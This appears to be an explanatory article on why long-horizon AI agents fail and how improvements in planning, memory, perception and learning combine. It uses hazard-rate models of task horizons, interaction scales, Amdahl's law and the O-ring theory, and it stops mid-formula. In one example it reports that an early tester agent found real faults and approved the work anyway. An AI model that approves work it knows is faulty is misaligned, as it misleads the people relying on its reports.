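# Bottlenecks in long-horizon AI agents: how improvements in planning, memory, perception and learning combine

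## Long tasks, agents and what it means for gains to combine

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that repeatedly acts through software tools and reads the results until it finishes a task. A long-horizon task needs many dependent steps, so an early mistake affects everything after it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes such tasks as "extended, interdependent action sequences" and observes that agents that do well on short and medium tasks often break down on them. Researchers disagree about whether one missing ability is holding agents back or several weaknesses are acting together. The answer determines how much a single breakthrough could achieve.

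### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's own computer. The software around the model is called the harness (some papers say "scaffold"). The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and generates either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a shell command. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop stops when the model produces a message without a tool call.

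In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file. The model's first tool call prints the file, and the harness adds its text to the prompt for the model's next step.

In this design, the model starts each call with only what the harness gives it, so the prompt has to carry the whole history and grows with every pass. Each model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) it can handle in one call, counting input and output. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls on one request, which may be enough to fill the window. Codex deals with this by compaction, in which the harness replaces the history with a much shorter substitute past a set number of tokens, and the loop continues. Whether the agent still has the information in hour three that it found in hour one therefore depends on the harness as well as the model. *Towards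 Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, treats long-horizon ability as a joint product of harness design and model training.

### Five abilities in one software task

In an engineering post, Anthropic described a run that began with a one-sentence request to build a fully featured, browser-based digital audio workstation, a program for composing, recording and mixing songs. The run took about four hours and cost $124. The harness divided the work among a planner, a builder and a tester, all running on Anthropic's Claude models.

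Planning means deciding what to do and in what order. Here the planner expanded the one-line request into a full product specification. When Anthropic left the planner out, the builder started coding straight away and produced an application with fewer features.

Execution means carrying out the individual steps correctly. Most of the four hours went to the builder, which wrote a working arrangement view, a mixer and playback controls. But users could not drag clips along the timeline, and the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound.

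The tester found those gaps through perception, an agent's ability to read the state of the world it is acting on. It operated the running program through a browser-control tool, clicking on things as a user would. But Claude cannot hear, so its feedback was less useful on whether the music was any good.

Memory keeps information available after it arrives. The agents passed specifications and test results to each other as files, and compaction kept the growing history inside the context window.

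Learning is improvement from experience. In the example, the builder repaired faults that the tester reported during the run, but a human engineer made the improvements between runs. Early versions of the tester would find a real fault and then approve the work anyway, so over several rounds the engineer read the logs, looked for bad judgments and rewrote the tester's instructions. An agent capable of continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience gained after training, would do this itself.

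These abilities are hard to separate in practice. If a record button captures no sound, the cause could be a coding error, a plan that never spelled out the feature, or a specification that had dropped out of the builder's context. The finished program looks the same in each case, which is a large part of why researchers run controlled experiments instead of diagnosing failures from the output alone.

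### Horizon, context and memory are separate things

Discussions of long tasks often run together three properties that belong to different objects. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, separate them. The horizon belongs to the task: it is the number of sequential decisions or actions the task requires. Context length belongs to the model. Long-term memory belongs to the whole system, and concerns whether information from one step or session is still available at a later one. (The 50% time horizon is a different measure again, and describes an agent: the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time.)

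Any of these can change without the others changing. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) presents a harness that runs each subtask in a fresh context and keeps a checked record of progress outside the model, so a model can complete a task with a very long horizon using only a short context. A model with an enormous context window has no lasting memory if nothing carries over between sessions. A chatbot that stores its user's preferences has long-term memory even if it never performs a long task.

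The distinction affects what each fix can do. A larger context window delays when the harness must discard something, but it doesn't help the agent remember anything in the next session. Compaction lets the agent continue past the limit but may discard a detail it needs forty steps later. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes one way to reduce that risk. The system stores every event in a permanent log outside the context window, and the harness can fetch earlier parts of it on demand, though the agent still has to look in the right part of the log.

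### One bottleneck or several

The first hypothesis is that a single ability limits long tasks, so supplying it would greatly increase success on them, while improving anything else would do very little. The second is that several abilities fall short at once, and the value of improving one depends on the state of the others. Chen and colleagues lean towards the second, writing that "no single component" determines whether long tasks succeed. However, their evidence is a classification of papers, which is better evidence of what researchers are working on than of what limits agents.

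Here, a bottleneck is an ability whose improvement would raise success more than an equal improvement in any other. An agent can have a bottleneck and still have interacting weaknesses, so the two hypotheses are ends of a range. Improvements are complements if they are worth more together than apart. For example, a tester that finds every bug is of little use to a builder that cannot fix them. Improvements are substitutes if they partly replace each other. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes two substitutes, a harness change and a better model, that fixed the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic had the harness clear the context and restart the agent from written notes. The next model, Claude Opus 4.5, no longer wrapped up early, so the restarts had become "dead weight".

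One way to measure such effects is an ablation, which removes one component, reruns the evaluation with everything else fixed, and measures the loss in performance. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, stresses that the result holds only for the configuration from which the component was removed. For example, a search tool might help only when a summarizer condenses its output. Removing the tool from the full system would then lower performance, but that loss wouldn't show how the tool performs without the summarizer.

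A factorial experiment tests every combination of components. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) uses one to test eight versions of an agent that translates mathematics into the proof-checking language Lean, covering every combination of three kinds of tool. The number of versions doubles with each added component, which is the main reason such experiments are rare. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) explains that changing one component at a time can miss gains that appear only when two components are combined. To save computation, its experiment started from a selected half of the sixteen combinations of four components.

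Ablations and factorial experiments test components that already exist. To estimate the value of an ability nobody has built yet, researchers use an oracle intervention, in which they give the agent one kind of perfect information and measure how much its success improves. In *LUMINA*, Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) did this in simple games where a program can compute the best next move, so they could give the agent a correct next subgoal, an exact record of the current state, or both.

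### Four meanings of "the gains add up"

Suppose an agent completes 20% of a set of long tasks, and improvements A and B each raise this to 40% on their own. If A and B do not interact, there are at least four reasonable predictions for the completion rate with both.

| Rule for combining the gains | Calculation | Prediction for A and B together | An observed 62% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates add | 20% + 20 points + 20 points | 60% | 2 points above |
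| Success rates multiply | 20% × 2 × 2 | 80% | 18 points below |
| Log-odds add | odds of 0.25 × 2.67 × 2.67 = 1.78 | 64% | 2 points below |
| Failure rates multiply | 80% × 0.75 × 0.75 = 45% failures | 55% | 7 points above |

Each rule corresponds to a different assumption about how the improvements work. An unimproved agent might complete 20 of 100 tasks. If A lets it complete 20 of the tasks it had failed and B lets it complete a different 20, the agent with both completes 60, and the gains in success rate add.

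If instead A and B each independently rescue a random quarter of the 80 failures, about five tasks fall in both groups and the total is 55. Pharmacologists call this rule of multiplying failure rates Bliss independence. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* illustrates it with two poisons that may attack different vital systems. The fraction of organisms unaffected by either poison is the product of the fractions unaffected by each one alone.

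The simplest chain of steps that must all succeed has two stages, and the chance of completing the task is the product of the chances of passing each stage. An agent that passes each stage 45% of the time completes about 20% of tasks. Doubling the pass rate of one stage to about 89% doubles the completion rate to about 40%, and doubling both pass rates quadruples it to about 80%.

The log-odds rule adds gains on the logarithm of the odds, which is the same as multiplying the odds. The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, so 20% is odds of 0.25 and 40% is odds of 0.67. The rule fits a picture in which each improvement adds a fixed amount to some underlying competence, and success rises with competence along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. Psychologists have long dealt with the same problem. *Discourse on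 measurement* gives the example of two influences that add in their effect on the strength of a memory but appear to interact when the experimenter measures the probability of recall.

Now suppose the experiment gives a success rate of 62% with both improvements. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, give standard formulas for three of the scales. Here *p*₀₀ is the baseline success rate, *p*₁₀ and *p*₀₁ are the rates with each improvement alone, and *p*₁₁ is the rate with both. The additive interaction, *p*₁₁ − *p*₁₀ − *p*₀₁ + *p*₀₀, is plus 2 points, so A and B look like weak complements. The multiplicative interaction, (*p*₁₁ × *p*₀₀) / (*p*₁₀ × *p*₀₁), is 0.78, where 1 means no interaction, so the same improvements look like substitutes. The corresponding ratio for odds is 0.92, which also makes them look like substitutes, but only slightly. On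 the failure scale they are complements.

Walter and Belo point out that if two improvements each have an effect, the absence of an interaction on one scale implies an interaction on another. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) proves that when two factors push in the same direction, the result expected from adding their effects is always lower than the result expected from multiplying them. In this example, any result between 60% and 80% is therefore better than additive but worse than multiplicative. One paper could describe a 62% result as "synergy" and another could describe it as "diminishing returns" without disagreeing about any facts.

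Chance makes interactions harder to measure. Jarmak cites Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus's analysis of 60,000 agent runs, in which scores from single evaluation runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, more than the gap between 60% and 62% or between 62% and 64%. An interaction is harder to estimate than a single score because it combines the errors of four measured rates. With 100 independent runs of each version in the example, the additive interaction of 2 points has a standard error of about 9 points. Reducing that error to 1 point would take nearly 9,000 runs of each version, and few agent experiments are anywhere near that large. Running all versions on the same tasks usually helps, because differences in task difficulty then partly cancel.

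Some findings do not depend on the scale. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that, in general, a change of scale can remove an interaction only if the interaction leaves the order of the outcomes intact. If A helps on its own but does harm when B is present, no rescaling will remove the interaction. Likewise, a combination that does worse than one of its parts does worse on every scale.

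*When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a result of this kind for agents that query databases and get five attempts at each question. The agents succeeded on 58.8% of questions when given written reflections on earlier failures, but on 52.9% when also given stored facts about the database. Judging from the logs, this may be because the reflections contained step-by-step plans that the agent followed literally, looking up table names that the stored facts already supplied. The direction of the effect is the same on any scale, but its size is uncertain because the drop amounts to three of 51 questions.

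### Floors and ceilings

Success rates cannot go below 0% or above 100%, which distorts comparisons near either end. Suppose an agent starts at 60%, and either A or B alone raises it to 80%. Adding the gains predicts 100% for both together, and multiplying them predicts 107%. No result can exceed either prediction, so no result could show complements on either scale, however strongly A and B reinforce each other. The other two rules still give usable predictions, 91% for log-odds and 90% for failure rates, but these are too close for an ordinary experiment to tell apart.

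It is also hard to tell how improvements combine when success rates are very low. If an agent starts at 1% and each improvement alone raises it to 2%, adding the gains predicts 3% and multiplying them predicts 4%, a difference of one task in a hundred. If it starts at 0%, the ratios are undefined. Worse, a task that requires two missing abilities will show no gain from supplying either one, so testing them separately would make both look useless.

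How much a gain of a given number of points matters depends on where it starts. *Refining Bayesian hierarchical MPT modeling* contrasts a move from 0.85 to 0.95 with one from 0.55 to 0.65. The first is almost three times as large on the log-odds scale. It also eliminates two-thirds of failures, while the second eliminates less than a quarter.

A finer-grained measure can detect changes that a count of correct answers misses. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports ablations, or removals of parts of a model, in GPT-2 small, an early language model that got 0% of 200 arithmetic problems and 99.5% of a set of copying tasks right. The ablations could not lower the arithmetic score, and on copying they could make the model much less confident without changing any answer. In both cases, the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer still changed.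 For agents, the closest equivalent is partial credit or step accuracy, the share of steps at which the agent takes a correct action. However, an agent that scores well on steps may still not finish its tasks.

When comparing models of different sizes, Rakhsha and colleagues instead gave larger models longer tasks until success rates were roughly equal, at about 30% in two of their games. In the third game the larger models never fell that low, so the researchers matched all sizes at about 75%. They did this because a large model that already completes most tasks has little room to gain from an oracle, which could make the missing ability look unimportant for large models. Matching success rates removes most of this distortion, but the large and small models then attempt tasks of different lengths.

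## How errors accumulate over the length of a task

Any agent fails eventually if its tasks keep getting longer. The simplest explanation treats a task as a chain of steps that must all succeed. Most other explanations relax some of its assumptions.

### The chain model

Suppose an agent takes each step correctly with probability *p*, whatever happened on earlier steps, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of completing *n* steps is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. Setting *p*ⁿ equal to one half and taking logarithms gives the length at which the agent succeeds half the time:

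*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

With a step accuracy of 99%, that is 69 steps. With 99.9%, it is 693.

The second agent is less than one percentage point better on a single step, but it can manage tasks ten times as long because its error rate is a tenth of the first agent's. When *p* is close to 1, the horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. At lower accuracies, the same percentage-point gain lengthens the horizon much less. Going from 90% to 91% lengthens it from 6.6 steps to 7.3, while going from 98% to 99% doubles it from 34 to 69.

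Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. An agent that is 99% accurate on each step needs half a percentage point more accuracy to double its horizon, then a quarter of a point to double it again, then an eighth. Its scores on a single-step test would seem to level off while its horizon kept doubling.

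The derivation assumes that step accuracy is constant and independent, and that the agent never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues make both assumptions only for illustration, and in their own experiments accuracy fell as a run went on.

Step accuracy also means little without a definition of a step. An agent that gets 99% of single commands right gets about 90% of ten-command blocks right. Its horizon is 69 steps if a step is one command and about 7 if a step is a ten-command block, for the same amount of work.

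### A half-life for agents

Human working time gives a common unit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has timed professionals on a suite of mostly software tasks and recorded how often AI agents complete the same tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, fitted a continuous version of the chain model to these data. It replaces steps with minutes of human work and gives the agent the same chance of fatal failure in every minute:

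success rate = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. Radioactive decay follows the same equation, so Ord calls *h* the agent's half-life. In this model, dividing up a task doesn't change the total risk of failure. An hour's work carries the same risk as six ten-minute pieces, or as one twenty-minute piece and forty one-minute pieces.

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. High reliability is only possible on much shorter tasks. The 90% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 90% of the time, is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours could therefore reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about four minutes or less.

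In an informal comparison, Ord's curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own S-shaped curve did, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. Ord's curve predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord judged to be within the margin of error. The curve fitted human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, their success rate would fall to about 0.4% at twelve hours, which is eight half-lives, but it was still above 20%.

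Ord offered the model as a starting point for others to test. A half-life combines every source of failure into a single number, so it cannot separate failures of planning, perception and memory.

### A failure rate that seems to fall

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which is a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. It adds a second adjustable number, the shape parameter *k*:

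success rate = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, this is Ord's half-life model. If *k* is above 1, the hazard rate rises with length, as it does for a car part that wears out. If *k* is below 1, the hazard rate falls with length. For example, when *k* is 0.6, it drops by about a quarter each time the length doubles.

Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the range as 0.6 to 0.9 for state-of-the-art models, against about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted in February 2026 that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate", because the estimate was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough to show this, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

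An agent with a five-hour horizon and a shape parameter *k* of 0.6 would succeed 35% of the time on a ten-hour task, which is twice its horizon, because 2 to the power 0.6 is 1.52 and 2 to the power −1.52 is 0.35. The half-life model predicts 25%. On a half-hour task, a tenth of its horizon, the agent would succeed 84% of the time instead of 93%. For a given horizon, a lower *k* therefore means a higher success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and a lower one on shorter tasks. With the human value of 0.37 and the same horizon, an agent would succeed 41% of the time on the ten-hour task and 74% on the half-hour task.

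Ord notes that *k* changed little as AI models improved, and nearly all the progress appeared in the other parameter, which scales the hazard rate at every length. The web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) explains that cutting the hazard rate by some factor at all lengths stretches every horizon by that factor, and that no other change does this. METR's 50% and 80% horizons had both been doubling about every seven months, which fits a uniform cut. This is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because METR (2026) warns that the two horizons are not fully independent, since both come from one fitted curve with only two parameters.

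### Settling in, or a mixture of easy and hard tasks

The METR data don't measure whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Each task has one length and each run has one final result, so the curve compares short tasks with different, longer tasks. A falling hazard rate could mean that most fatal mistakes come early, when the agent misreads the request or fails to get the software running, but it could also reflect differences between the tasks.

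A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve, even if the hazard rate were constant within every task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of fifteen minutes. The overall success rate would be 73% for fifteen-minute tasks, 45% for one-hour tasks and 36% for two-hour tasks. The first fifteen minutes would appear to end 27% of runs, while the whole second hour would appear to end only about a fifth of those that remain, because nearly all the hard tasks would have failed by then.

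Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that any Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard rate. If the curve across tasks has a shape of 0.6, the shape within each task could be 0.6 or anything higher, including values above 1, which would mean the agent becomes more likely to fail as the task goes on. In one simulation, Zhao gave each task a constant hazard rate but varied the rate between tasks. The fitted shape was 0.53, lower than the roughly 0.6 that Ord cites for real agents.

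Tasks do differ in this way. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined repeated attempts by the same AI model at the same METR task. If success depended only on the model and the task's length, about 60% of these sets of attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Much of what determines success is therefore fixed by the pairing of model and task before the run begins. This supports the mixture explanation, though it doesn't rule out some settling in as well.

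Zhao uses repeated runs of the same task to estimate whether the hazard rate changes within tasks. Two runs of a task share its difficulty, so the chance that both succeed equals the chance that one run would survive twice the accumulated hazard. If the hazard rate is constant, one run would accumulate that much hazard on a task twice as long. If the rate rises within tasks, the equivalent task is less than twice as long, and if it falls, more than twice. In the newer of METR's two data releases, the median factor across models was about 1.6, which suggests a rising hazard rate. The whole 95% interval was below 2 for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none of the ten when Zhao included only tasks with measured, not estimated, human completion times. No model's interval was entirely above 2 in any version of the main analysis.

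Even this method works only if the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested the equivalent assumption on arithmetic problems in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another. Each 24-step problem was identical to the first half of a 48-step problem. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole problem, but in only 573 of 800 when another 24 steps followed. The drop was larger for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, whose success rate on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when another 48 steps followed. For both models, the largest part of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B.

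If METR's longer tasks are also harder from the start, comparing tasks of different lengths will make hazard rates appear to rise within tasks when they may not. Arithmetic differs greatly from agent work, so nobody knows how large this effect is in practice. The horizon data do not establish that hazard rates fall as agents work through a task, and the evidence that they rise depends on longer tasks not being harder from the start. Designers of new benchmarks can easily apply Zhao's remedy, which is to build longer tasks by extending shorter ones and to record whether each run is still on track at fixed points.

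Occasional failures on trivial tasks can flatten the curve too. In a research note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that every run on a task shorter than 15 minutes counted as a success. Although this improved the model's record, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Some of the apparent decline in hazard rates may therefore come from slips on very easy tasks, which are weak evidence of how agents behave on long ones.

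### Task length as a difficulty rating

Jacob Hilton's alternative, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, begins from the fact that a longer task is more likely to contain one especially hard part. As a rough approximation, the difficulty of the whole task is the difficulty of its hardest part. Hilton turns this into a contest. The task draws a number of random values in proportion to its length, the AI model draws a number of values in proportion to its ability, and the model succeeds if it holds the highest value of all. Every draw is equally likely to be the highest, so the model's chance of success is its share of the draws:

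success rate = *h* / (*h* + *t*)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians use to rate competitors such as chess players. A competitor's odds of winning are the ratio of its score to its opponent's. On a task twice as long as its horizon, an agent has one-to-two odds of succeeding, or a 33% success rate.

The formula, plotted against the logarithm of task length, gives the S-shaped curve that METR already uses, and it predicts a slope of about 1. Hilton ran METR's code and found slopes between 0.71 and 1.13 for 14 AI models, and 0.56 for humans. Noise in the measured human times would flatten the curves, which could explain why most of the slopes are a little below 1.

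Hilton's explanation also predicts that different AI models have similar slopes, and later work supports this. METR found that one slope shared by all AI models predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than a separate slope for each. Nguyen and Fithian got the same result on 11 of 12 measures. This does not favour Hilton's explanation over Hamilton's curve, because Weibull curves that share one shape parameter also have the same form for every AI model.

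In a reply to Hilton, Ord agreed that random difficulty is part of the real phenomenon but found it odd to count only the hardest part of a task. Ord suggested it would be more natural for the agent to face the parts one after another, each with its own chance of success. The chain model, where all parts are equally hard, is then one extreme, and Hilton's model, where only the hardest part counts, is the other. Hilton thought an ideal model would combine the two, but that the data were too noisy to fit one.

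If long tasks fail because small slips accumulate, agents need to be more careful at every step. If they fail because of one hard part, agents need the specific ability that part demands, and could still fail without it even if they were almost perfect on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian's unanimous runs fit the second explanation fairly well, because random slips would make some runs of a task fail and others succeed. However, runs would also be unanimous if hazard rates differed greatly between tasks.

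The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI models and found that difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

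The curves are hard to tell apart near the 50% horizon, where most of the useful data are. They diverge at the extremes:

| Curve | Success at a tenth of the 50% horizon | At twice the horizon | At ten times the horizon | 99% horizon, as a fraction of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 93% | 25% | 0.1% | 1/69 |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 84% | 35% | 6% | 1/1,160 |
| Difficulty rating, slope 1 | 91% | 33% | 9% | 1/99 |

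For an agent with a five-hour horizon, the 99% horizon is about four minutes on the first curve, sixteen seconds on the second and three minutes on the third. METR found that the Weibull curve and its own S-shaped curve predicted held-out tasks about equally well, so existing data don't show which is right. METR has about 230 tasks in its whole suite, but estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled.

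Even the 80% horizon depends on how the statistical model treats variation in task difficulty. Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at about 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length. For a randomly chosen task it was under a minute, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's own for recent models, and suggested that the difference came from how the two analyses handled tasks with estimated times.

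### Noticing and repairing errors

The chain model treats every error as final, but agents can run tests, see that something has failed and fix it. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and repairs 90% of its errors straight away. Only one step in 1,000 then does lasting damage, and the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693, just as if step accuracy had improved to 99.9%. Halving either the error rate or the share of errors that the agent fails to repair doubles its horizon, and halving both quadruples it.

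Step accuracy alone is a poor guide to how long a task an agent can finish. Two agents that both get 99% of steps right can have horizons that differ by a factor of ten. The measured horizon also depends on how researchers score a run. Sinha and colleagues count a task as complete only if the model makes no mistakes, so a model that goes wrong gets no credit for recovering.

Repair also weakens Ord's 2025 conclusion that the good fit of a constant hazard rate suggests agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. An agent that promptly repairs a steady 90% of its errors still has a constant hazard rate, only a lower one. Its success curve has the same shape as it would without repair, but the half-life is ten times as long. The shape alone is therefore not enough to tell whether an agent rarely errs or errs often and repairs most of its errors.

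Repairing errors on later steps changes how the success rate depends on task length. Suppose the agent makes an error on 1% of steps and, once something is wrong, has a 10% chance of fixing it on each later step. The task succeeds if no errors remain at the end. The success rate then falls to about 91% and stays there however long the task is, because the agent repairs errors as fast as it makes them. By comparison, the chain model predicts a success rate of 0.1% on a task of 693 steps.

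Some errors cannot be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If one error in ten is of this kind, success again declines towards zero as tasks get longer, but slowly, and the 50% horizon is more than 600 steps. Almost all of the decline comes from these irreversible errors, which occur on only one step in 1,000. Making backups might therefore lengthen this agent's horizon a great deal, while preventing the other nine-tenths of its errors would barely lengthen it.

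Chen and colleagues describe the assumption that errors compound independently as a useful null model that experiments have not confirmed. In their reading of the literature, long runs tend either to go well or to derail catastrophically, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict what triggers a derailment. Either rare, unrepaired errors or a mixture of tasks that the agent can and cannot do would produce that pattern.

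Better recovery might also explain why humans' success rate falls more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, but noted that pooling results from people of different ability would have the same effect on the curve.

Zhao tested recovery more directly by giving Qwen3-8B the second half of the 48-step arithmetic problems as a new problem, starting from the correct midpoint. The error rate returned to the level of a short problem. The restart also shortened the lists in the prompt and removed the model's earlier reasoning, so the experiment cannot show which of these changes helped. In practice, an agent would first have to find out whether its own midpoint was correct.

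## How separate abilities combine, and why fixing one has a limited effect

The simplest way to estimate how much improving planning or memory would help is to split the half-life model's single hazard rate into a separate rate for each ability.

### Adding up the sources of failure

Suppose planning errors end an agent's runs at a constant rate of λ₁ per hour. The chance of working for *t* hours without one is e^(−λ₁*t*). Memory, perception and learning have their own rates. If the four sources are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is the product of the separate chances, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

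success rate = e^(−λ₁*t*) × e^(−λ₂*t*) × … = e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)*t*)

Success probabilities multiply, in other words, and hazard rates add. Setting the success rate to one half gives the horizon:

50% horizon = ln 2 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

Suppose an agent has hourly hazard rates of 0.04 for planning, 0.03 for memory, 0.02 for perception and 0.01 for learning. The total is 0.10, so the agent's horizon is ln 2 / 0.10, or about 6.9 hours.

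| Perfect abilities | Remaining hazard per hour | 50% horizon | Multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 6.9 hours | 1 |
| Planning | 0.06 | 11.6 hours | 1.67 |
| Memory | 0.07 | 9.9 hours | 1.43 |
| Perception | 0.08 | 8.7 hours | 1.25 |
| Planning and memory | 0.03 | 23.1 hours | 3.33 |
| Planning, memory and perception | 0.01 | 69.3 hours | 10 |

Planning is the bottleneck, but perfecting it less than doubles the horizon. Perfecting planning, memory and perception together makes the horizon 10 times as long, whereas multiplying their individual gains gives only about 3. Perfect perception adds less than two hours to the original agent's horizon, but 46 hours if the agent already has perfect planning and memory. It removes 0.02 failures per hour in both cases, which is a fifth of the original agent's failures and two-thirds of the improved agent's.

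None of this requires the abilities to help each other. On a ten-hour task, the original agent succeeds 37% of the time. Perfect planning multiplies that rate by 1.49, perfect memory by 1.35, and both together by 2.01, the product of the separate gains. But the same two improvements together lengthen the agent's time horizon by more than the product of their separate effects, so finding this pattern in horizons is weak evidence that two abilities interact.

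### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists have known the same limit since 1967 as Amdahl's law. If a programmer makes a share *p* of a program's work run *s* times as fast, the whole program speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The speedup never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*), however large *s* becomes. If a part takes 40% of the running time, speeding it up can make the program at most 1.67 times as fast. The invented agent gains the same factor from perfect planning, because planning causes 40% of its failures. Halving its rate of planning errors gives a factor of 1.25 and cutting the rate tenfold gives 1.56, so eliminating the remaining errors adds little.

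*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) extends the law to any number of parts, each with its own speedup. The total speedup is the harmonic mean of the individual speedups, weighted by each part's share of the original running time. With shares of the hazard as weights, the same formula gives the factor by which an agent's horizon grows. If learning causes a tenth of failures, cutting planning, memory and perception errors tenfold while leaving learning errors unchanged multiplies the horizon by only 5.3, because learning then accounts for more than half of the remaining failures.

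*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to people who delegate work to AI agents. The serial part is the novel portion of a job, which needs human judgment. If that is 10% of the work, adding agents can speed up the job by at most ten times. The paper also cites Gustafson's law as a counterpoint, since people can use the extra capacity to do more routine work in the same time instead of finishing a fixed job sooner. Users of an agent with excellent perception and poor memory could likewise give it more of the tasks that need little memory. A benchmark with a fixed set of tasks would not measure that benefit.

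In practice, gains can also fall short of the Amdahl limit. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports an experiment that timed teams of language models on work divided up in advance. As teams grew, tasks with independent parts sped up most, and heavily sequential tasks hardly sped up at all. Even for the most divisible tasks, the speedup stayed well below the limit. An agent's horizon could fall short similarly if a fix causes new failures, for example if a more detailed plan crowds other information out of the context window.

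### The O-ring theory

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) presents a closely related model of teamwork, named after the component whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Making a product requires several tasks, and a worker's quality, *q*, is the expected share of the product's full value that remains after that worker's task. A *q* of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product or a certain loss of 5% of its value. Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes independently, so expected output is proportional to the result of multiplying all the workers' qualities together. Halving quality in two tasks therefore cuts expected output by 75%, however good the other workers are.

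The summed-hazard model is an O-ring model in which each ability has a quality of e^(−λ*t*) on a task of *t* hours. Kremer was mainly interested in the incentives that arise because qualities multiply. An improvement in one step of production is worth more when the other steps go well, so firms with excellent staff bid most for another excellent worker, and people of similar skill end up working together. By the same logic, better memory is worth most to the developer whose agent already plans and perceives well.

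Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs do not add up to one good one. *Does AI speed up research?* reports that, as of March 2026, AI agents seemed able to find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional work, but running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth.

The assumption is less likely to hold when a reliable test can identify a correct result. With such a test, an agent that succeeds half the time would succeed 75% of the time in two tries, if the tries were independent. But Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at METR's tasks usually all succeed or all fail, which implies that a second try adds much less than 25 percentage points.

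### From weakest link to full substitution

The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function covers a whole range of rules for combining inputs, including Kremer's product. For two equally weighted inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, it is

output = (½*x*₁^*r* + ½*x*₂^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

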